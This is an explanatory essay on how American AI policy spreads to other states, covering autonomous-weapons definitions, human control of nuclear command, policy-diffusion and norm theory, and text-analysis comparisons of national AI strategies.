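# How American AI policy influences other states: national strategies, autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear command

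## Autonomous weapons, nuclear command and the meaning of human control

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapon systems. No other country had a formal policy on the subject at the time. Washington has since also pressed other nuclear-armed governments to promise that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Both efforts stem from the worry that militaries will hand so much of their work to computers that no person really decides when to use force. The two debates also share loosely defined terms, above all "human in the loop". Two governments can both promise "human control" and mean quite different things by it, so the terms need defining before anyone can ask who copied them from whom.

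### Who selects the target

A weapon's "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, choosing to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack a target until a person has selected or authorised it. A fighter pilot who finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires a guided missile at it is in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's missile defence may work this way, because missiles can arrive too quickly or in too large a number for an operator to approve every shot.

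A weapon with the human out of the loop operates without human approval or supervision. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, as its example. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles an area for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks.

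The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system, in substance, as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This covers the Harpy and also the warship's missile defence, which picks its own targets even though a sailor can override it. It does not cover the pilot's missile, which the department calls semi-autonomous because it engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a munition that hunts for any tank of that model would be autonomous.

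The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition but emphasises what the user cannot know. Something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike by matching a generalised target profile. ICRC (2026) argues that the person who switched the weapon on therefore cannot tell in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where.

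Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and the Harpy needed only ordinary software. The most advanced general-purpose AI models have no publicly known role in American autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 note *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

An operator controls a remotely piloted drone from somewhere else. If that operator chooses each target, the human is as much in the loop as a pilot in a cockpit would be. People easily confuse these drones with the Harpy because neither has a pilot on board.

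Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Israel's "Gospel" system as processing battlefield data and producing recommendations. Under the American definitions, a weapon system that points out possible targets is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator makes the decision. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports that most military AI today is advisory, and warns that so much data passes through these systems that people may lack the time to assess the recommendations. An operator who quickly approves a long list of targets is still formally in the loop, even if their judgment is poor.

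Whether a weapon has a human in the loop also depends on where the loop is taken to begin and end. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to fire at a hostile aircraft. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and works out how to hit it. The loop includes a human if it is drawn around the decision to fire, but not if it is drawn only around the missile's flight.

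The American standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on lethal autonomous weapons notes that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The Red Cross, campaigners and many governments favour a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the Red Cross view as requiring people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. They also found that governments still interpret the concept in widely different ways. The American phrase has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate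 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### From warning to launch

Deciding where to draw the loop is harder with nuclear weapons, because a launch comes at the end of a long chain of people and machines. Officials call the whole apparatus nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It differs from country to country and much of it is secret, but the American version is fairly well documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 reports that, by some estimates, the American version consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

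The chain starts with ground radars and infrared satellites that detect missile launches. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War. According to SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, rule-based AI identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. This software follows rules its developers wrote in advance. Machine learning, which draws its patterns from data instead, could also help detect and track missile silos, aircraft or mobile launchers before anyone fires.

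Then somebody has to assess whether the signals mean an attack. The American system draws on two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared. AI can enter here by merging many streams of data into one picture. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, already has a tool called Pathfinder that can combine data from more than 300 sensors, as Mishra and Reiner recount. (A tool that merged the two sources too early might weaken the check that their independence provides.)

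A false alarm at this step could be disastrous. In 1983 the partly automated Soviet warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and indicated an American missile attack, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A system built on machine learning might do better than Oko, but Su and colleagues stress that there have been few nuclear crises to train it on.

If the warning stands, the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, hold an emergency conference with the president to describe the attack and set out the options. Software could summarise the evidence, or draft and rank the responses. US Strategic Command, which would carry out a launch order, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. But Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games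 which found that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can contribute directly to escalation.

The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule that decision. Missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose. In principle, a machine could make the decision instead. Governments reject this more readily than any other use of AI in nuclear command. According to the European Leadership Network (2025), the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) seem to agree, at least implicitly, that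 humans must make the decision.

AI can still shape the decision through the warning and advice that reach the president. Faster detection might give leaders more time to think, but it might also push them to react faster, which SIPRI (2025) warns could increase the risk of miscalculation.

The president then transmits the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, confirming their identity with codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". Hardened satellites and relay aircraft connect the command to the forces, including submarines at sea. Automation is old at this stage too, since rule-based software already helps to send launch orders securely. Finally, Strategic Command prepares the weapons for the chosen option, and the bombers, submarines or land-based missiles launch. Rule-based software helps with missile targeting and guidance, and machine learning might improve both.

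A promise to keep a human "in the loop" could cover only the president's decision, or every step from radar warning to missile launch.

### Directives, pledges and treaties

The value of such a promise depends partly on the kind of text that contains it. The weakest is an internal directive, an order from a ministry to its own staff. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the Defense Department. It does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, and it allows waivers, as Human Rights Watch (2023) complained. The department can also replace it at will, as it did in January 2023. A statute is harder to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reported.

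Britain pledged unilaterally in its 2022 defence AI strategy to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. A later government may normally drop such a pledge, unless the state intended it to be binding under international law. On that ground, the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France was bound by its public statements about ending its atmospheric nuclear tests. It would probably be hard to show such intent from a line in a strategy paper.

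A joint declaration is a government's promise to particular partners, so it is more awkward to break, but it usually creates no legal duty. In the United States, such a political commitment may not need Senate action. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with that statement.

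Still, non-binding statements can last. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, and the American, Russian and Chinese leaders did so again in November 2026. New START, the binding treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired nine months earlier.

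A UN General Assembly resolution has the support of many governments and no single state can veto it, but for the most part it only recommends action. In practice, resolutions often start a process. Under resolution 80/58, governments and other participants met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, and Human Rights Watch prepared *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as a briefing for those talks. Russia and Pakistan submitted written statements on the subject in response to an earlier resolution, 79/239, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

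A treaty is the strongest form of international commitment. It binds only the states that join it, and the United States needs the Senate's consent before it can join.

This ranking is by legal force, which differs from influence. A directive that binds only Pentagon staff can still be a model for a foreign ministry, and a treaty that the major military powers refuse to join may do little to change how they fight.

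### Where governments negotiate

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty restricting weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Since 2024 an expert group has worked on recommendations for the November 2026 Review Conference. Delegations were still sharply divided at the group's March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

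The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, cover military AI in general, not only weapons. The texts that governments endorse there, such as the "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 meeting in South Korea, are not legally binding.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dates from 1968, and its members meet at periodic review conferences, most recently in 2022 and 2026. The recognised nuclear powers submit reports and working papers at these conferences, some of which now include promises about human control. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty.

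*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the 2012 American definition of an autonomous weapon was widely used in the international debate. The Red Cross definition matches it almost word for word, yet the Red Cross wants binding prohibitions and restrictions on these weapons, while the United States permits them. The Red Cross may have borrowed the American wording without the policy, but the match doesn't prove even that, since two bodies describing the same kind of machine may well arrive at similar words. Each American policy therefore raises the questions of what, if anything, spread to other governments, and whether it spread by imitation, alliance, diplomacy, economic leverage or rivalry.

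## Why states copy one another, and how influence can be shown

In the 1980s and 1990s, governments across the world sold off state companies, opened their borders to foreign capital and began to hold free elections. Some observers credited American power, working partly through the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Others thought countries were competing for investment, or that certain ideas had become popular. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on these changes, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) sorted the explanations into four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

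All four are kinds of diffusion, in which one state's choice changes the chance that another state makes the same choice. Anyone who claims influence has to show that the null hypothesis is wrong, which is that each government decided for its own reasons and would have done the same if the others had done nothing. This four-part scheme was built for markets and elections, but it fits arms policy fairly well.

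### Four ways for a policy to spread

In coercion, a strong state changes a weaker one's incentives through threats or rewards, such as a loan with conditions or access to a market. Most theorists assume that the weaker state would otherwise have refused the policy. To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify the coercer, show that it wanted the policy and trace the channel through which it applied pressure. The states that depend most on the coercer should also be the ones that adopted the policy. If the IMF was behind a reform, heavy borrowers from the IMF should have adopted it more often than other states.

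Even then it is hard to prove that a government was unwilling. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist James Vreeland's argument that governments often take IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. A strong state may also exert softer pressure without intending to. Mexico, for example, liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada signed a free-trade agreement, because staying outside had become less attractive.

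Competition can spread a policy without any threat or communication between governments. When one government cuts taxes on investors and capital starts to move, its competitors cut theirs too, even if they liked the old rates. Their only gain is keeping what they would otherwise have lost. If competition is the cause, states should follow their closest competitors, whether or not those are powerful. A state's general openness to world trade is weak evidence of this.

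Duane Swank tested this in an article in the symposium, using the American tax reform of 1986. The rich countries that followed the reform most closely had free-market institutions like the American ones, and Swank concluded that they were competing with the United States for investment. This competition was not the main reason for reform in the more coordinated economies of northern Europe. Because governments with similar institutions might have favored the reform anyway, Swank also took account of domestic explanations such as each government's political orientation.

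In weapons policy, states compete for security instead of capital. A government that expects its rival's weapons to react faster than its own has a reason to loosen its rules, whatever it thinks of the rival's policy.

States learn from one another when one tries a policy and others see the results and revise their beliefs about whether it works. Economists model this as Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with a rough guess, adjusts it with each new result, and becomes surer the more consistent the results are. A government that learns this way is more likely to choose a policy that works, though it can also draw the wrong lesson. Officials have limited time, so they tend to look at the most successful countries or at those they already talk to. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments responded strongly to evidence that shrinking the public sector helped the economy,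 and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did.

If states learn from one another, adoptions of a policy should rise after it visibly succeeds abroad. This test is hard to apply to rules on autonomous weapons. Wars show how well a weapon performs, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a rule about human judgment works, and the accidents it prevents leave no record.

In emulation, a state copies a model of how a proper state behaves, and gains standing or a sense of belonging among the states it regards as its peers. Adoption should then depend little on a policy's results and more on shared language, religion or history, or on professional bodies and campaign groups that promote the policy. Another sign of emulation is a gap between what states sign and what they do. Strang and Chang found that many countries had ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing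 welfare rights, but that welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. Simmons and colleagues suggest that poorer governments may have accepted the norm but lacked the money to carry it out, rather than signed in bad faith.

States can copy another state without being asked to. *Following the Leader*, a book on alliances, argues that the victor of a major war forms a core alliance with other great powers, and that lesser states then treat this alliance as the standard for credible military cooperation, even though the victor actively avoids imposing the model on them.

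These mechanisms overlap, and Simmons and colleagues concede that coercion is especially hard to tell from emulation when the leader is a dominant power. More than one can also operate at once. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons studied treaties that protect foreign investors and found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors had. Countries that drew on IMF resources also signed more often, which may reflect pressure. Signings rose in years when the treaties went along with more foreign investment, which suggests learning. Region, common language and colonial history made no difference, so Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found no sign of emulation. Separating the mechanisms in this way requires a large number of treaties, and there are far fewer policies on military AI to compare.

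Among the channels of American influence, economic leverage is a form of coercion and rivalry is a form of competition. Imitation is learning if the follower looked at results and emulation if it did not. Alliance and diplomacy are better thought of as routes through which any of these four mechanisms can operate. An ally might copy a Pentagon rule because it admires the Pentagon, because joint exercises persuaded it that the rule works, or because it worries about losing American protection.

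### Copying armies

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, argued that rival states come to copy the military methods of the strongest. No world government protects states from one another, so a state that fights in an outdated way may lose its independence.

Resende-Santos (2007) extended this argument in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* and tested it on Argentina, Brazil and Chile. South American officers had long admired the French army, but Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1870–71. According to a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), this victory made the three countries want to copy the Prussian army. They had already copied Britain's naval practices, choosing for each service the country that seemed best at it. Resende-Santos sees such copying as a way for a state to build up its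 own strength instead of relying on allies, and argues that states copy more when their surroundings are more dangerous.

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, describe three processes that make organisations of every kind alike. Organisations give in to pressure from those they depend on. They imitate others when they are uncertain about their goals or their technology, and usually choose a model that looks successful or legitimate. They also hire professionals who learned the same standards in similar schools. A defence ministry that has to write its first AI policy, with little idea of what the technology will do, faces much the same uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell describe.

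The Prussian case cannot show which account is right, because the army that had just won also had the most prestige. If fear of defeat drives copying, threatened states should copy most and should choose what works. If uncertainty drives it, safe states will copy too, and they may copy features that don't help them in battle. Colin Elman tested both explanations on American and Soviet tank forces between the world wars. *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, a Chinese article on military emulation, reports that he found each explanation only partly accounted for the two cases, with the realist one doing somewhat better.

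Many states with good reason to copy others were slow to do so or never did. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, makes this objection to neorealism and argues that a theory must also account for a state's power to extract resources from its society. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

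Any ministry can quickly copy a policy paragraph about human judgment, but checking whether a weapon's operators can really exercise that judgment takes engineers, test ranges and money. If Horowitz is right about what limits copying, American wording should have spread further than American procedures, and a count of similar documents would exaggerate how much other armed forces have changed.

### From campaign to norm

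Some policies eventually become norms, shared expectations about how states ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages.

A norm emerges when particular people campaign for it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. He then helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the treaty that requires armies to spare medical staff and the wounded. Such campaigners can rarely force a powerful state to do anything, so they have to persuade some governments to adopt the norm first, usually by working through an organisation.

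Once enough governments have accepted the norm, it passes a tipping point and adoption speeds up in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. The early adopters press the rest with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions. Governments give way because they want legitimacy or want to fit in, or because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Finally, the norm becomes so familiar that few people debate it, as with the rule that armies should spare medics.

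The evidence for a tipping point comes largely from votes for women. Finnemore and Sikkink date the start of the campaign to the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. By 1930 twenty states, around a third of those then in existence, had granted women the vote, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. No country did so before 1930 without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without any such pressure, as one would expect if the push now came from abroad. Support for a ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster, from about 60 states in May 1997, again roughly a third of the total, to the 124 that signed the treaty that December.

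Finnemore and Sikkink concluded, as a rule of thumb, that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states have adopted them. They admitted that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when they would. Many norms never get that far. The campaign against alcohol failed, for example, although many of its organisers had also worked on the successful campaign for women's suffrage.

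Which states make up that third also matters. A state is critical if the norm would not achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because both produced mines, whereas a country that neither made nor used them was not. French and British support in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. Moral stature can also matter, as when South Africa's decision on land mines under Nelson Mandela swayed other African governments. The United States is critical to any norm about nuclear command because it has one of the two largest arsenals, and a promise of human control that left it out would achieve little.

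Powerful states do not always adopt norms early, though. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later. Norms can also grow out of what armed forces do, without a campaign or declaration to start them.

### Why similar policies prove little

If a dozen governments publish similar AI policies within a few years of the American one, they may have copied it, or they may have reached similar policies independently because they were looking at the same technology, reading the same research and hearing from the same companies. Simmons and colleagues discuss a similar argument about trade, made by Jeffry Frieden and Ronald Rogowski. They held that falling transport and communication costs had made closed economies more expensive to maintain everywhere, so governments opened up without having to watch one another.

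Alliances create a different problem, because allies tend to have similar political systems, enemies and laws of war, which is partly why they became allies. If Britain and Australia adopt a rule after the United States does, they may be following Washington, or they may be acting on the views that made them American allies. Researchers who compare the texts of national AI strategies face both problems, and some of them doubt the influence of great powers. Singh, Dua and Shehu, for example, argue in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance* that the states outside the leading group are more than followers.

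A small model shows how deep the difficulty goes. All the numbers in it are invented. Let p be the chance that a state without a policy on autonomous weapons adopts one in a given year, and let A be 0 until the state's leading ally has adopted such a policy and 1 afterwards. Then

p / (1 − p) = b × m^A

The left-hand side is the odds of adoption, b is the odds before the ally acts, and m is the ally's influence. If the yearly chance of adoption is 5% before the ally acts, b is 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.0526. If m is 2.2, the ally's adoption raises the odds to 0.1158, and the yearly chance becomes 0.1158 / 1.1158, about 10.4%. The null hypothesis is that m is 1, meaning the ally makes no difference.

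The state's chance of adopting within five years rises from 23% to 42%. Among twenty such allies, the expected number of adopters rises from 4.5 to 8.4.

Now add a technology that worries everybody. Let T be 0 before it arrives and 1 afterwards, and let s be its effect:

p / (1 − p) = b × m^A × s^T

If m is 1, so that nobody influences anybody, and s is 2.2, the yearly chance is again 10.4% and 8.4 of the twenty allies adopt. If the technology comes from the leader's own laboratories, the leader may well write its policy in the year the technology arrives. A and T then change together, so the allies' adoption dates are not enough to distinguish m from s.

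States outside the alliance help a little, as the expected number of adopters after five years shows:

| Invented case | Of 20 allies | Of 20 other states |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The leader influences its allies | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| The technology moves every state | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| The technology moves only states that think like the leader | 8.4 | 4.5 |

If the other states adopt just as fast as the allies, the technology is the more likely cause. If they do not, the leader may have influenced its allies, or the allies may already have thought alike, and the numbers are the same in both cases. Chance also matters with so few states. Even if nothing changes, there is about a 6% chance that eight or more of the twenty allies will adopt within five years.

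The shape of the adoption curve doesn't reliably show influence either. Privatisation, financial opening and democracy all spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, in the S-shape that researchers associate with diffusion. But a technology that steadily becomes more pressing can produce the same shape even if no government copies another, as long as a few react quickly, a few react slowly and most fall somewhere in between.

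### Four tests of influence

So adoption counts need help from other evidence. Four tests are useful, and none of them is enough alone.

To show influence, the follower must have acted after the leader. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, warn that analysts who ignore the sequence can mistake coincidence for communication or coercion. Publication dates can mislead, because officials show drafts to their allies. Acting first is also weak evidence of influence if others follow much later. The United States passed its main competition law, the Sherman Act, in 1890. According to *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws*, only a handful of industrialised countries had such laws until the 1970s, but the number then grew from around twenty in 1980 to over a hundred in 2006. The American example had existed throughout,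 so something else must explain the timing of that growth. Cases are most informative when the leader acted well before or well after the technology appeared, because A and T then change at different times.

**Shared wording** is stronger evidence of copying when the same words would be unlikely without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a phrase appears in 80% of texts that borrow from the American one. If it also appears in 40% of independent texts, finding it only doubles the odds that a government borrowed. If it appears in 1% of independent texts, finding it multiplies the odds by eighty. "Selects and engages targets" is closer to the first case because it is a natural way to describe an autonomous weapon, while "appropriate levels of human judgment" is much more distinctive. Two governments may also share wording because both copied a third text, such as a NATO document.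 And wording can be borrowed without the policy behind it, as may have happened with the Red Cross definition.

A documented channel between two governments shows that influence was possible. The South American case is convincing largely because the governments hired German and French officers to direct their reforms. Resende-Santos (2009), in *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America*, considers this evidence so direct that there is little need to worry about how faithful the copies were. For AI policy, the equivalents would be a training programme, a clause in an arms deal, the minutes of a working group or an official who recalls where a paragraph came from. The evidence is stronger if the states with the most contact also adopted first, as Virginia Gray found among American states whose officials were in close touch. Governments' accounts of their own motives deserve some caution,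 because a minister may want to flatter Washington or present a borrowed idea as home-grown.

**What happens when the leader reverses.** In the model, the leader's withdrawal sets A back to 0 and leaves T at 1, since the technology still exists. If adoption then slows or followers repeal their policies, that is good evidence that the policy depended on the leader, unless a new threat made every state change course at once. Coerced states should drop it fastest. If the policy keeps spreading, the result is harder to interpret, because the followers may never have needed the leader, or they may have followed it at first and later come to believe in the norm.

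The United States supported the idea of a land mine ban early on but refused to back the treaty, and the ban kept spreading among other states anyway. Washington continued to explain why it still needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take those explanations as a sign that the norm had reached the United States too, because without the norm it would have had nothing to justify.

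## Whether other states' AI strategies follow the American one

In October 2016 the White House published a survey of artificial intelligence and the questions it raised for government, along with the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which set priorities for federal research. A third report, on automation and the economy, came out in December. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, and China and Finland had theirs by the end of that year. Faveri and Bhasin looked for such strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states and counted 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025, with about 30 more in preparation.

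Most national AI strategies are civilian documents about research, skills and industry. They are the broadest record of how governments have responded to AI, so if American policy spreads by example, its influence should be visible in them.

### Who went first

Researchers disagree about which country published the first national AI strategy. In *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) begin with the American research plan of 2016. They say policy circles usually treat it as the first statement of American AI strategy, and that over 60 countries then followed with policies of their own. But they later name Canada and China as the first countries to publish national plans. Faveri and Bhasin say Canada was first. They count only documents that deal solely with AI and cover a whole country, and their yearly totals start in 2017. The American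 plan arguably fails that test, because it mostly set research funding priorities for federal agencies. But the Canadian strategy was also narrow, putting C$125 million mainly into research institutes and the recruitment of scientists.

One could also date the American strategy from February 2019, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. In that case the United States followed other states, since eight of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin analysed date from 2017 or 2018.

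Whichever date is right, the gaps are short. Canada acted five months after the first American reports, which left officials little time to read a foreign plan, adapt it and find the money. The rush could also be a response to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul in March 2016. Within days the South Korean government announced a fund of roughly $860 million for AI research, seven months before the White House published its first reports. The technology and the American policy arrived almost together, so the dates alone are weak evidence that other states were following the United States.

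### What the strategies have in common

The alternative is to compare the texts. Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies, including updated versions from the same country, and listed the goals, approaches and principles they found. They then reread each strategy and marked every item as present or absent, keeping the passage that justified the mark.

Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national AI research and 68 endorse the ethical use of AI. Building national capacity is a goal in 61, and becoming a leader in AI is a goal in 59. Commitments that would burden a government or limit what it can do are less common. Human rights are a goal in only 23 strategies, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation or concentrate on legislation. National security is a goal in 15, perhaps because many governments deal with it in separate defence documents.

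The high numbers are weak evidence of American influence, because almost any government writing about AI would promise to fund research, whether or not it had read the American plan. Human rights goals would be better evidence if they had spread, but they haven't.

Faveri and Bhasin also report that the strategies have grown more alike since 2020. This finding is harder to judge because they compared yearly totals of how often each item appeared, while the number of strategies ranged from 18 in 2019 to five in 2022. They considered using percentages but thought the yearly samples were too small. They suggest that early movers, which they name as Canada, China and Finland, set the language for later strategies, but they also write that the causes of convergence remain underexplored. Their sample excludes 11 strategies that were not in English, which leaves out Argentina, Chile and Colombia.

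### Measuring the distance between two strategies

Singh and colleagues analysed the AI strategies of 53 countries, the European Union and six UN or UN-associated bodies in a 2026 study in *International Affairs*. They used a topic model called Latent Dirichlet Allocation rather than a hand-made list of items. The model treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities attached. A farming topic, for example, would give high probabilities to "crop" and "soil". Researchers do not define the topics in advance. The algorithm uses the words that tend to occur together to estimate which topics, in which mixtures, would best account for the texts.

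The results depend on settings the researcher chooses, such as the number of topics. To reduce this dependence, the team built thousands of models with different settings, pooled about 2,400 candidate topics and merged similar ones until 18 were left.

Once every strategy is a mixture of topics, one can measure how far apart two mixtures are. The team's 2023 report grouped countries by their Hellinger distance, a common choice that *HADES* (2023), a tool for comparing sets of similar documents, also offers. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of topic i in two documents, the distance between them is

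H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ × qᵢ))

It is 0 if the mixtures are identical and 1 if the documents have no topic in common. Take three invented strategies:

| Strategy | Research | Regulation | Farming and health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| B | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 36% | 64% |

For A and B, the research topic contributes √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48, and regulation contributes the same. The sum is 0.96, so the distance is √0.04, or 0.2. A and C have only regulation in common, which contributes 0.36, so their distance is √0.64, or 0.8. B and C are about 0.72 apart. A clustering program would therefore join A and B first, then add C.

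The distance between two documents is the same in either direction, and its calculation does not use their dates. So even a very small distance cannot show which government copied the other, or whether both copied a third.

In the 2026 study, the United States, China and Canada each had a topic that no other country shared much, and Japan shared its topic with South Korea. The American topic combined benchmarks, test facilities and bias testing with defence, while the Chinese one leaned towards theory, hardware and unmanned equipment. Most European strategies clustered together, as did most Latin American ones. The World Bank shared a topic with several developing countries. The main result, according to *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), a Project Syndicate essay by J.P. Singh, who leads the team, is that China and the United States do not cluster with any other state. Singh and colleagues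 conclude that the leading powers' influence is hard to find in Latin American, African and Asian strategies.

If many governments had closely copied the American plan, some of their strategies would probably be near it, so its isolation is evidence against large-scale copying. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because how isolated the two powers appear depends on how finely the model divides the topics. Suppose two strategies are entirely about research. If the model has a single research topic, the distance between them is 0. If it splits that topic into an American variety and a Chinese one, the distance becomes 1, even though the text of both strategies is unchanged.

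Something like this seems to have happened between the team's own studies. The model in the 2023 report, built on the plans of 53 countries and the European Union, put the United States, China and Japan in one topic, whose leading words included "workforce", "hardware" and "benchmark". It put Canada in another with Britain, India and Singapore. *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’*, an article by the same team for the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), reports that the American, Chinese and Japanese plans stopped sharing a topic once the researchers included documents from ministries and agencies.

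The words that distinguished the American documents in that larger collection included "FDA" and "NIST", the names of two American agencies. A foreign government that copied an American rule would naturally substitute its own agency's name, which would reduce the resemblance measured by the model. Language can also create a cluster. One word that linked the Latin American group in 2023 was "axis", a machine translation of the Spanish *ejes*, meaning broad objectives. The team, which saw many Spanish officials with their Latin American counterparts at a 2023 conference, suspects that the region's governments learned this approach from Spain. But Spain published its full national strategy in December 2020, after Mexico and Colombia had published theirs.

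*A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), which relied less on vocabulary, also found few matching strategies. It rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six elements, including data management, governance and target industries. The United States and Canada, which both have a claim to be the first mover, received opposite ratings, with the United States high on all six elements and Canada low on all six. No country had the same profile as the United States, and only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. These three pairs are weak evidence of copying. If all 729 possible profiles were equally likely, chance alone would produce about 0.8 matching pairs among 34 countries, and more if some ratings are common.

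In earlier work, Denford and colleagues also found relatively few similarities between culturally similar countries. This fits poorly with the regional clusters in the topic models, possibly because neighbours describe their plans in similar words even when the plans differ.

Other studies of these texts also find common themes in varying proportions. *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence* identified six narratives in the policies of 33 countries, and their prominence varied by country and over time. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of Chinese, European and American policies that found significant differences in their priorities. These results are evidence against wholesale copying of the American strategy, but governments may still have taken the idea of having a strategy from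 the United States and filled it with their own concerns.

### Did China imitate the American plan?

*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does conclude that Chinese AI policymaking lagged behind American policymaking and imitated it. Min and colleagues applied to countries DiMaggio and Powell's idea that organizations imitate others when they are uncertain. They compared the American research plan of October 2016 with the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which China's State Council issued in July 2017. Both plans make research and development the main task and call for a trained workforce, technical standards and collaboration. Min and colleagues also based their conclusion on the two countries' later policies.

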